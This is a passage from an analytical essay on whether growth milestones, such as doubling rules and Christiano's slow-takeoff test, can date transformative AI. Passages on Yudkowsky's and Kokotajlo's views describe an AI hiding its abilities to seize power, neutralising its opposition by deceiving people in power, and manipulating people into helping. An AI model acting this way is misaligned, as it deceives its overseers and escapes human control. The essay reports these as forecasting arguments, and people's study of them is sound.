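A rise half as large therefore takes four times as long to recognise. World growth has had a standard deviation of roughly two percentage points since 2000, mostly because of the slumps of 2009 and 2020 and the rebound in 2021. In calmer periods, the standard deviation is closer to one point. The table starts from 3% growth and rounds the required number of years up to a whole number.

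| Rise in mean growth | Years needed if *s* is 1 point | Years needed if *s* is 2 points | Years needed if *s* is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, to 4% | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 2 points, to 5% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 points, to 6% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 points, to 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 points, to 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With *s* at two points, it takes 4–16 years to recognise a rise of one or two points, but a rise to 30% stands out in its first year. It would still stand out that quickly if the world economy were several times as volatile as it has been. Even for a threshold of 6%, ruling out noise takes far less than ten years. The ten-year period in that question therefore makes more sense as a way to ask about lasting growth than as a way to filter out random variation.

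The formula gives a minimum number of years, *n*. If growth really has risen by *D*, the average after *n* years has only an even chance of exceeding the two-standard-deviation threshold. Raising that chance to about 98% takes four times as many years. With *s* at two percentage points, a rise of two points would then take 16 years to establish, while a rise to 30% would still take only one.

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' median forecasts of average US growth for 2045–2049 differ by only one percentage point with and without the assumption of rapid AI progress. If US growth varies by about two points a year, chance can easily move a five-year average by up to 1.8 points. Even if both medians were exactly right, the growth figures for those five years might not be enough to tell whether rapid AI progress had occurred.

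Economists who use a filter like the one in *Growth Accelerations* have to estimate growth before the change as well as after it. Comparing two averages of *n* years each doubles the required *n* to 8*s*²/*D*², so with eight years on each side, *D* must be at least as large as *s*. This is approximate because the filter uses fitted lines instead of plain averages, but it suggests that eight years is reasonable for the median acceleration of four percentage points and rather short for one that barely meets the minimum of two in a volatile country.

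All of this assumes that one year's growth has no bearing on the next year's. In real economies, good years often follow good years, as in a long boom, so each extra year adds less information. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next is *r*, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, the required number of years is multiplied by about (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), which almost doubles it when *r* is 0.3.

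A rebound breaks the assumption of independent years in the other direction, because growth is fast when output has just fallen. Over the whole slump and recovery, the fall and the rise cancel out more quickly than independent years would. But if the measurement starts at the bottom, it includes only the recovery, and the formula becomes badly misleading. If *s* is two percentage points, growth of 30% is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean, which is practically impossible as random noise. Yet the recovery from 75 to 100 is growth of 33%. Data from ordinary years contain almost no information about how often such disasters happen.

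Requiring consecutive years of high growth can give some protection here, because a recovery alone can sustain fast growth for long only if output fell very far. The table shows how far output must have fallen for a recovery to its old peak to exactly meet each rule.

| Consecutive years required | Fall needed at 15% a year | Fall needed at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 2 | 24% | 41% |
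| 3 | 34% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 73% |

Requiring five years of 15% growth would exclude pure recoveries from losses of less than half the world's output. A peak clause excludes pure recoveries of every size without requiring the extra years. So if a rule has a peak clause and a 30% threshold, neither noise nor a pure recovery is a strong reason to wait several years. The remaining concern is that a boom caused by AI could still end early.

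## The view that output must complete a doubling

A multi-year rule fixes how long growth must last but not how much output rises in that time. Five years of 30% growth multiply output by 3.7, while five years of 50% growth multiply it by 7.6. A doubling rule instead requires world output to reach twice its starting level within a stated number of years, so the required increase is fixed and the time it takes depends on how fast output grows.

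### The arithmetic of doublings

To double in *n* years at a steady rate, output must grow by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year.

| Time to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 16 years | 4.4% |
| 23 years | 3% |

When growth varies, the yearly growth factors have to multiply to at least 2. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

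ln(1 + *g*₁) + ln(1 + *g*₂) + … + ln(1 + *g*ₙ) ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.693

A year of 30% growth adds 0.262 to the natural log of output, which is 38% of a doubling, and a year of 3% growth adds about 4% of a doubling. Slow years therefore also count toward the doubling, and without a time limit the rule would be useless, because the world economy already doubles about every two decades.

If output must double within four years, it must grow by an average of at least 18.9% a year. Growth can be uneven, but a short burst must be far faster to meet this requirement than to meet a ten-year average of 6%. The table shows how fast output must grow in the fast years if it grows by 3% in the others.

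| Fast years out of four | Growth needed in each fast year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 19% |

A single year of 30% growth passes a one-year rule but not a doubling rule, because with three ordinary years around it, output ends only 42% higher. However, a doubling rule takes longer to identify a sustained boom. If output grows steadily at 30% a year, it is 69% above its starting level after two years and 120% above it after three, so annual statistics show the doubling two years after they show the first year of 30% growth.

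The choice of a doubling is arbitrary. The threshold could instead be a 50% rise in output, which would take a year and a half in the same boom, or a tripling, which would take a little over four years. Doublings are popular mainly because they make it easy to compare very different periods, since a doubling is the same proportional change whether it takes a thousand years or one.

### What Cotra's definition requires

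The best-known link between transformative AI and a doubling comes from Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, in the passage nostramus quotes. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that causes the tenfold rise in world growth, to 20–30% a year, assuming people use it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Cotra concludes that if someone develops such software in year *Y*, the world economy would more than double by year *Y* + 4.

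The doubling follows from the growth rates, though only narrowly at the lower end. Four years of 20% growth multiply output by 2.07, and four years of 30% growth by 2.86. Cotra introduces the doubling with "This means that", which suggests that it illustrates the tenfold acceleration rather than adding a separate requirement. Davidson seems to have understood it that way, since his *Takeoff speeds report* gives a roughly tenfold rise in growth as an example of transformative impact and leaves out the doubling. Cotra also warned, when announcing the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that its quantitative estimates were very much in flux.

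The two readings can give different answers. If annual growth climbs from 3% to 5%, 10%, 20% and then 30% in the four years after the software appears, it has risen tenfold, but output is only 80% higher. Anyone who requires the doubling would have to reject this software or wait another year. In her arithmetic, Cotra implicitly assumes that growth jumps to its new rate at once. Conversely, steady growth of 19% a year doubles output in four years but is only about six times the present rate.

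The assumption about profitable use matters more than the choice between these readings. Open Philanthropy's older definition, which Muehlhauser quotes, covered AI that "precipitates a transition", so a transition had to happen. Under Cotra's definition, software can qualify in the year someone develops it, even if laws and habits keep it out of most workplaces. Suppose someone develops such software in 2035 and world growth rises only to 6%. Output would take 12 years to double, too slow for any four-year test. Transformative AI would still have arrived in 2035 under Cotra's definition if full use would have brought growth of 20% or more.

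Assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable protects the definition against slow adoption. But estimating how fast the economy would have grown under that assumption requires an economic model, because national accounts record only actual growth. The assumption is also less clear than it seems, because profits depend on the law. If a licence to use the software costs more than the software would earn, using it is unprofitable, and it is uncertain whether the assumption is meant to remove that cost.

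Cotra dates transformative AI to *Y*, when the software exists, and uses the following four years only to describe how strong its effect would be. So the definition usually cited for the doubling requirement does not require waiting for a doubling. It would do so only if one dropped the assumption about the software's use and required recorded world output to double within four years.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

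In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used doublings for a different purpose, to define a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and forecasters disagree about how long it will last. Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, checked this pattern against history.

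The test classifies how fast change happens, not when transformative AI arrives, so a takeoff in 2035 could count as slow and one in 2090 as fast. Someone who wants a milestone still has to choose one of the doublings. The choice matters because growth of 18.9% a year is already far outside modern experience, and growth of 100% is more than five times that rate.

The words "complete" and "before" are essential. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years, from 100 to 109, and then doubles to about 219 in the fourth. Output has more than doubled over the four years, but only because of the one-year doubling. If that interval counted, every takeoff would be slow. Requiring the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling finishes would not help much. Shortly before the one-year doubling finishes, output is already up by nearly 100% on the year, and with three earlier years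 of ordinary growth it has already doubled over four years. The test can separate fast takeoffs from slow ones only if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins, which is how AI Impacts reads it.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. This is slightly stricter than Christiano's wording, since an eight-year doubling followed by a two-year doubling has a ratio of exactly 4 but still satisfies Christiano's test. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by ratios slightly below 2, and put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

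A slow takeoff in this sense can be very quick by ordinary standards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano sketched a future in which output doubles in ten years, then in five, two and one, though he said he had little idea which decade the acceleration would start in. If growth is steady within each of these doublings, the first complete four-year doubling ends about eight months into the two-year one, 16 months before the one-year doubling begins. Anyone using the four-year doubling as a warning would have those 16 months to collect the statistics, agree on what they meant and act on them.

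### When AI output triples every year

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that a slow takeoff might not look like decades of slightly faster growth, because AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until shortly before it transforms everything. A reply in the discussion uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output.

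The table shows how this works, with the added assumption that human output grows 3% a year. Human output in year 4 is set at 100, and the figures are rounded.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | |
| 1 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 23.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53.3% |
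| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 101.5% |

Output multiplies by 2.2 between years 0 and 4, before the one-year doubling begins. This takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though AI grew from little more than 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. Growth first exceeds 30% in year 4, the same year that output completes a doubling within four years. When growth accelerates this sharply, a doubling rule gives its result no later than a one-year rule does on annual figures, whereas it took two years longer in the steady 30% boom.

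This classification is sensitive to the assumptions, however. Without any growth in human output, the four-year increase would be a factor of 1.98, just short of a doubling. If AI output quadrupled every year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about half as much as people did. Total output would then be only about two thirds higher than four years earlier, so this would count as a fast takeoff. The boundary is therefore roughly a yearly tripling of AI output, and nobody can forecast that growth rate nearly precisely enough to know which side of the boundary it will fall on.

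Human and AI work may also complement each other, so that people with AI produce more than the two would separately. Weaker AI would then raise output earlier, making a slow takeoff more likely. Physical bottlenecks can have a similar effect by delaying the one-year doubling. In the model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive work by AI would raise GDP only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stayed the same. Going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might then raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

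### The objection that growth may stay ordinary until the end

All of these examples assume that AI has a large economic effect before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this assumption online. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling, he predicts that no four-year doubling will come before it.

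One of his reasons is that regulation slows the use of new technology. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that approval takes up most of the remaining time, so designing it in an hour would gain very little. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, since governments can keep such cars off the road but a hostile AI would act without their approval.

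Yudkowsky also thinks an AI planning to seize power might pretend to be weak. If it could hide 95% of what it was doing, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, and in the meantime it would contribute less to growth than it could.

Yudkowsky's deeper disagreement with Christiano is about thresholds. He thinks AI could have nearly all the necessary ingredients and remain economically minor until it acquired the last one. Similarly, a nuclear pile that almost sustains a chain reaction produces hardly any power, and chimpanzees share most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but have far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world.

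Christiano replies that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology a little earlier, and that this version is usually still valuable. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before AI that is great at it. He considers chimpanzees a poor comparison because evolution was not selecting them for making technology. Companies do select AI for usefulness, so they are unlikely to leave a simple improvement with enormous economic value undiscovered for long. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In April 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) gave the four-year doubling a 57% chance of coming first.

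Christiano's reply is stronger against the argument about thresholds than against the one about regulation. Mediocre AI may well exist for years before powerful AI, but total output can double first only if people use mediocre AI across much of the economy. Competition gives them a strong reason to do so, since a country that held back would fall behind others. But if powerful AI arrives only a year or two after mediocre AI, adoption would have to be extraordinarily fast for the doubling to come first.

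If Yudkowsky is right, a year of 30% growth would not arrive in time either, so his objection applies to growth milestones in general and is no reason to prefer a one-year requirement over a doubling.

### Four-to-one jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts wanted to know whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. It used Wikipedia's estimates of gross world product, most of them from a dataset by the economic historian Brad DeLong. For each date, it calculated the number of years, *n*, that output had taken to double. It then checked whether output had ever doubled in 4*n* years or less before the *n*-year doubling began.

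Output almost always had. The check turned up two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC.

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, world output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000.

Records for the period before the second of these doublings are so sparse that AI Impacts had to estimate how long a doubling took then. Towards the end of that period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and it would have had to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At the same pace, that would have taken 45,000 years, well over the 24,000 allowed. AI Impacts considers this exception likely but less clear than the other.

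The doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC appears to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list. Davidson calculated from Roodman's data, for the *Takeoff speeds report*, that the doubling of output that ended in 1500 took 539 years and the next three took 223, 83 and 33 years. Each of those three took between a third and a half as long as the one before. By Christiano's standard, the Industrial Revolution, which is used to define transformative AI, was a slow takeoff, while the agricultural revolution, the other common comparison, may have been a fast one. History is therefore a rather weak argument for either side.

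The ancient figures are also not very reliable. DeLong derived early output from population estimates, using a simple relation between population growth and output per person, so a doubling of output in 4000 BC is largely a doubling of estimated population. The estimates are centuries or millennia apart, so a faster doubling in between could easily go unnoticed. AI Impacts' page also has a note from May 2020 that its spreadsheet for the check was temporarily wrong.

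### A doubling that starts from a trough

AI Impacts describes a third episode that narrowly misses the list. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and any such earlier doubling rules an episode out. The episode came close because output fell between 1100 and 1300, which lowered the starting point for the next doubling and left output in 1300 at less than twice its level 1,200 years earlier.

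AI Impacts suggests that this may be a different kind of case from the ones it was looking for. Daniel Kokotajlo, the study's corresponding author, is blunter in a comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay that rejects growth milestones altogether. He discounts the growth around 1350 as an artefact of recovery from various disasters.

A doubling rule can lead to the same mistake over four years. If output falls by a fraction *d* from its peak and then doubles, it ends at 2(1 − *d*) times the old peak.

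| Fall before the doubling | Output after the doubling, if the old peak was 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 25% | 150 |
| 40% | 120 |
| 50% | 100 |

The last row is a pure false positive because output has doubled but the world is no richer than before. For this to happen, the world would have to lose half its output and fully recover within four years, whereas a rule requiring 30% growth in one year could be met by recovering from a loss of 23%. The rows in between are a more likely source of confusion. After a fall of 25%, output could recover in one year, grow by 14.5% a year for three more, and count as having doubled. That would be a spectacular boom, but output would be only 50% above its previous peak.

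A peak clause also solves this problem. It requires output at the end of the four years to be at least double the highest level recorded up to the start of that period. After a fall from 100 to 75, output would have to reach 200, an increase of 167%. Recovering to 100 would leave output no closer to the threshold than it was before the slump.

### Whether one doubling is much or little

A single doubling looks small compared with the major eras of economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes two million years of world output as a sequence of eras, each with a steady growth rate. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, the eras have these doubling times.

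| Era | Doubling time | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

Hanson thought the economy was still moving towards the 6.3-year doubling time for industry, but output was doubling about every 15 years. He also fitted a simpler model, which needs an extra period between farming and industry. That period has a doubling time of 58 years and lasts only 3.2 doublings, and he found it hard to interpret.

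If the pattern continued, a completed doubling at a much faster pace would be an early sign of a new era, with perhaps seven or eight more doublings to follow. At 30% a year, eight doublings take 21 years. Hanson's preferred model gives a much shorter doubling time of about two weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow about fiftyfold in a quarter, and the choice between requiring a one-year doubling and a four-year doubling would hardly matter.

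But there is little evidence for the pattern. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years and only two completed eras of economic growth. His numbers come mainly from DeLong, as Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* points out, so they are not an independent check on AI Impacts' results. The same history may also show continuous acceleration with no separate eras, a possibility that *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open.

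Hanson's eras also include only the cases in which fast growth spread to the whole economy. He observes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they almost always slow down as they run into the limits of its size, and only very rarely speed up the rest. Someone watching the first doubling could not yet tell whether the growth behind it would spread or slow down. According to the figures in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output doubled in the 15 years up to 1975, faster than ever before, but then took 20 years to double again.

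## The view that the milestone should not wait for growth

Under any growth rule, people learn that transformative AI has arrived only after it has changed the economy. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this may be too late. He thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

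The point of no return could be the day an AI with the wrong goals goes into use, or the day it finishes training. It could also come years earlier, if less advanced systems have already set events on a bad course. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably be a long period in which people gradually lose influence over the future, rather than a literal day.

He does not discuss how long growth should have to last, but his argument implies that any duration requirement would further delay an indicator that is already late. If the point of no return comes two years before growth picks up, a one-year requirement would be met three years after that point, and a five-year requirement seven years after it.

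### Why growth could lag behind danger

Kokotajlo treats faster growth as an effect of what AI can do. He doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will speed up the world economy within about twenty years. Any acceleration must therefore come some time after AI acquires the abilities that cause it. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

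The point of no return would also be an effect of what AI can do, but perhaps of different abilities and after a different delay. The two events would coincide only if the abilities were closely related and the delays similar, and Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that. He gives many reasons why the point of no return might come first, including these:

- New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than people to take over their jobs, but a political faction might gladly use a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run.
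- Speeding up the world economy means designing and testing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Politics and war can be quicker. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- An AI might only have to neutralise its opposition, which Kokotajlo describes as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. It could do so by supporting the respected people who already think the safety measures worked.
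- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market.
- AI tools for persuasion might damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI creates.
- Dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, in Kokotajlo's estimate, while none can noticeably speed up world growth, by which he means raising it to something like 9% a year.

Research tools might also improve so quickly that researchers build several better inventions before the first has spread widely enough to raise growth, and at least one of these could be dangerous almost immediately. Still more powerful systems would then appear during each additional year of growth that the definition required.

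Barnett, who has bet money on explosive growth, adds historical evidence in a comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly restructuring, and that such technologies may at first reduce output, productivity and employment. If AI did the same, a growth test would initially be misleading, because growth would fall as the transformation began.

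GDP may also miss some of the activity, because it doesn't count unpaid help. Kokotajlo agreed with a reader who suggested that an AI could build dangerous machines without paying anyone, for instance by manipulating people into helping.

Even a gradual acceleration in growth might not be reassuring. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. Bottlenecks then hold back progress, so output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people had lost control before growth rose.

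In another scenario, there are many warnings, including small accidents and very profitable AI products, but companies take years to deploy their inventions around the world. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. People who followed AI research would have seen the jump coming, even though GDP growth had looked normal until then.

Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain of this, and he accepts that the point of no return could come just as growth rises, or years later. He concludes that the two are loosely connected. If he is right, ordinary growth of about 3% a year is very weak evidence that the point of no return is still far away.

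### Christiano's doubts about the order

According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to rise first, because he thought AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products. Companies could therefore deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one existed.

This is a good reply to the argument about slow deployment. It also weakens Kokotajlo's argument that if the abilities arrive together, takeoff is too fast for growth figures to help, and if they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come first. Abilities that arrive separately can still come in a predictable order, and companies have a strong incentive to develop the profitable ones early.

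Kokotajlo also asked Christiano how likely he thought several of the scenarios were. Christiano warned that he was making up the numbers on the spot.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| A one-year doubling of world output starts before a four-year doubling has finished | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it speeds up growth | 10% |
| Many actors become able to make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | 5% |
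| At some point before growth speeds up, AI makes influential people's beliefs worse on balance | 50% |
| The leading projects deploy AI so narrowly that growth does not speed up | 5% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks because it includes even a brief, slight net harm. Christiano said he would give a lower probability for a larger or longer-lasting effect. He also did not think that most of these events would necessarily be a point of no return before growth. Still, 25% is a high probability for a fast takeoff, in which growth would give little warning. Someone who accepted all of Christiano's numbers would have good reason not to rely on growth alone.

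### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. People outside Europe had arguably passed a point of no return long before they could have seen the danger in growth figures.

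Christiano replied that Europe was already growing at an extraordinary rate by 1700. He relied on historical population data, which are better than the data on output.

| Period | UK population growth per year | World population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

Christiano pointed out that even a growth rate of 0.14% a year would have multiplied the economy by about 4,000 over the 6,000 years before AD 1000. The usual estimates are closer to 50.

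Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his argument would still hold. In his figures for world output, 1700 was the first date at which an observer might have suspected a new era of faster growth, assuming the observer dismissed the fast growth around 1350 as recovery from disasters. Christiano objected that the observer should then measure growth over a period long enough to include the disasters, such as 1000 to 1500. Average growth over those centuries was unusually high, even though the disasters should have lowered it.

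Christiano then translated the history into a modern scenario. US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Observers conclude that a new era may have begun only at the end of the seven-year doubling, although strange things have been happening for years. Christiano said this would not surprise him.

Kokotajlo answered with a version that begins with a pandemic or an economic crisis. The economy then doubles in seven years with the help of many kinds of new technology, but until about year five economists can still respectably call it "catch-up growth + noise". He asked Christiano whether that was fair. He also conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a large gap between the point of no return and faster growth.

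Catch-up growth after a crisis is unlikely to explain five years of growth this fast. Output that doubles in seven years grows 10.4% a year, so it is 64% higher after five. If the economy's normal growth is 3%, catch-up can explain the whole rise only if the crisis left output almost 30% below trend. If output had fallen to 10% below trend, growth at this rate would return it to trend in about a year and a half. Noise is an even weaker explanation, because growth seven points above normal is far outside the usual variation.

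A written rule would help here because nobody would have to wait for economists to agree, but it would need a suitable threshold. Growth of 10.4% is below the 15% and 30% thresholds and does not double output in four years, so this boom would not qualify under most of the popular rules even if it lasted all seven years.

### A transformed world at 1% growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that growth has to rise for AI to be transformative. In a reply to Karnofsky's writing on transformative AI, he imagines the world economy growing by only 1% a year for another 150 years. AI could still change society's values and fix them in place, which is much of what people fear from a faster transition.

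Output would be about 4.4 times as large at the end, compared with 84 times at 3% a year, and no single year would stand out. If Vinding is right that such a world could count as transformed, neither high nor lasting growth is necessary.

He also thinks the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is too vague. By his figures, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. One could argue that existing computers have already had as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. It is also unclear how to attribute growth to software if the growth depends on software but software's share of the economy stays the same.

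Karnofsky agreed that the concept was vague and said he would not simply ask superforecasters to forecast it. But he thought it pointed to something important and had not seen a better way to do so. He added that a footnote in Cotra's report allows for AI that is transformative without affecting GDP in the way she describes.

Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Vinding objected, asking how a concept too vague for checkable forecasts could suit a forecast tied to a specific year. Answers to the FRI survey were inconsistent, so Karnofsky's caution about superforecasters looks justified.

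Karnofsky's own forecasts focus on whether AI systems can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He compares this to watching the temperature of water before it starts to bubble. Vinding replies that going from 90% to 99% automated science could take years and leave growth much as it is now. Karnofsky expects enough automation to speed up science dramatically, but admits he has not proved this.

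Growth tests cannot detect Vinding's slow transformation. However, any test that could would need somebody to decide when 150 years of gradual change had become a transformation, and reasonable people might choose dates decades apart. A growth figure comes from a public table that predates the argument, and neither side can easily redefine it after seeing the result. For a bet, that may be worth the risk of missing some real transformations.

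### Control without growth

Ben Snodin, who published his personal forecasts of AI progress, allowed for a transformation without high growth. He gave a 57% chance that AGI would not have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. To get this figure, he multiplied a 90% chance of no global catastrophe, a 70% chance of no extraordinary rise in growth and a 90% chance of no other great change in the world's course.

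The remaining 43% consists of 27 percentage points for extraordinary growth, 10 for catastrophe and 6 for other changes. More than a third of his probability of a transformation therefore came from events that a growth test might miss. His standard for growth was also demanding, at more than 20% a year for perhaps a couple of decades. Twenty years at 20% would multiply output by about 38.

Lukas Gloor objected in a comment that any test requiring a certain percentage of growth over some number of years is too narrow. AI systems might first secure influence over the future and turn to the economy later. They might win a war that destroys most of the economy except for some protected computing and production centres. Or they might mainly advise governments and stay out of business. Gloor thinks where the point of no return lies matters more than whether AI transforms the economy one, two or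 four years after its invention.

Snodin replied that he had given such cases a small probability and had not thought much about the different forms they might take. Gloor's objection applies however many years of growth are required, because output falls in Gloor's war scenario and the takeover would not meet a one-year rule or a five-year rule.

### Irreversibility in place of duration

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, who study the effects of AI on society, propose a test that does not depend on growth. They ask whether AI leads to change that is practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important parts of life. They reserve the term "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

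A test of irreversibility can replace a duration requirement. People who require several years of growth use elapsed time as evidence that a change will last, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask directly whether the change is permanent. A recovery from a slump fails their test because it only restores earlier conditions. A takeover completed in an afternoon can pass if nobody can undo it, and so can Vinding's slow transformation.

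It is hard to know when a change has become irreversible. Nobody can measure this the way a statistics office measures output, because it depends on what would happen if people tried to reverse the change. They may not try, or they may try too weakly for the failure to prove anything. The word "practically" also calls for a judgment about how much hardship would make reversal impractical, since a society might be able to give up a technology only by accepting mass poverty.

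Christiano raised the same problem about the point of no return. He was not sure he and Kokotajlo had ever settled what it meant, because it depends on who is trying to return and what they can do. If people only do what they were going to do anyway, the outcome may have been inevitable since long before AI. With unprecedented political will, Christiano thought growth would most likely exceed 100% a year before the point of no return. People who agree on the facts can therefore place the date many years apart.

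The people who would have to declare that the point had passed may also be unreliable. In Kokotajlo's scenario of neutralised opposition, these are the people in power, and an AI succeeds by convincing them that nothing is wrong. Growth statistics would keep appearing whatever they believed, but by then the statistics would only be a record of what had happened.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo suggests judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people have become, how many projects share in the progress, and how strange the world is. He accepts some loss of precision because he would rather work hard to make a relevant definition precise than adopt a precise one that misses what matters.

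Some public measures may also move earlier than GDP. When a reader suggested the share prices of companies such as Google, Kokotajlo agreed that shares in AI companies were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though he thought some of his objections still applied. Investors can bid up a share price years before the profits arrive, but they can also bid it up in a bubble, and a high price does not show whether people still control the technology behind it.

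## Recessions, pandemics and wars as false positives

Slumps and recoveries in the world economy have so far been much too small to trigger the usual growth tests for transformative AI. Since 1961, annual world output growth has ranged from −2.8% to 6.6%, according to Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth*, so even the best year did not reach half of a 15% threshold. Growth in individual countries has varied far more, and some countries would have passed such a test decades before AI had any effect on the economy.

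### World output since 1870

The record year was 1964, when world output grew by 6.6%. Output per person grew by 4.4%, according to the World Bank data in *Constant GDP per capita for the World* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Population grew by 2.1%, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World*, and 1.044 × 1.021 = 1.066. In the World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020), Kose and Sugawara find no global recession in the 1950s or 1960s, so the 1964 growth was not a rebound from one.

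The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) describes the 2020 recession as the deepest since the Second World War, with output per person falling by nearly 4% worldwide and declining in close to 90% of economies. The rise in output per person in 2021 was the largest after any of the five global recessions since 1960.

Even so, the rebound was modest compared with the growth that a test would look for. Reversing a fall of 2.8% takes growth of 2.9%. Since growth in 2021 cannot have exceeded the record of 6.6%, output that year was at most 3.6% above its 2019 level, which is less than 2% a year over the two years. A Manifold user's figure of 9% for 2021 is well above the range of the inflation-adjusted data.

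According to the World Bank, output per person in 2025 was about 10% higher than in 2019 but still about 1% below its pre-pandemic trend. A return to trend could in theory satisfy a 15% peak clause after a long enough slump, but this recovery fell far short, even though it was the strongest global recovery in six decades.

In three of the five global recessions since 1960, total output did not fall, so there was no drop to recover from. Kose and Sugawara define a global recession as a year in which output *per person* falls. In 1975, 1982 and 1991, total output grew by 1.1%, 0.4% and 1.3%, but population grew faster. Total output fell only in 2009 and 2020.

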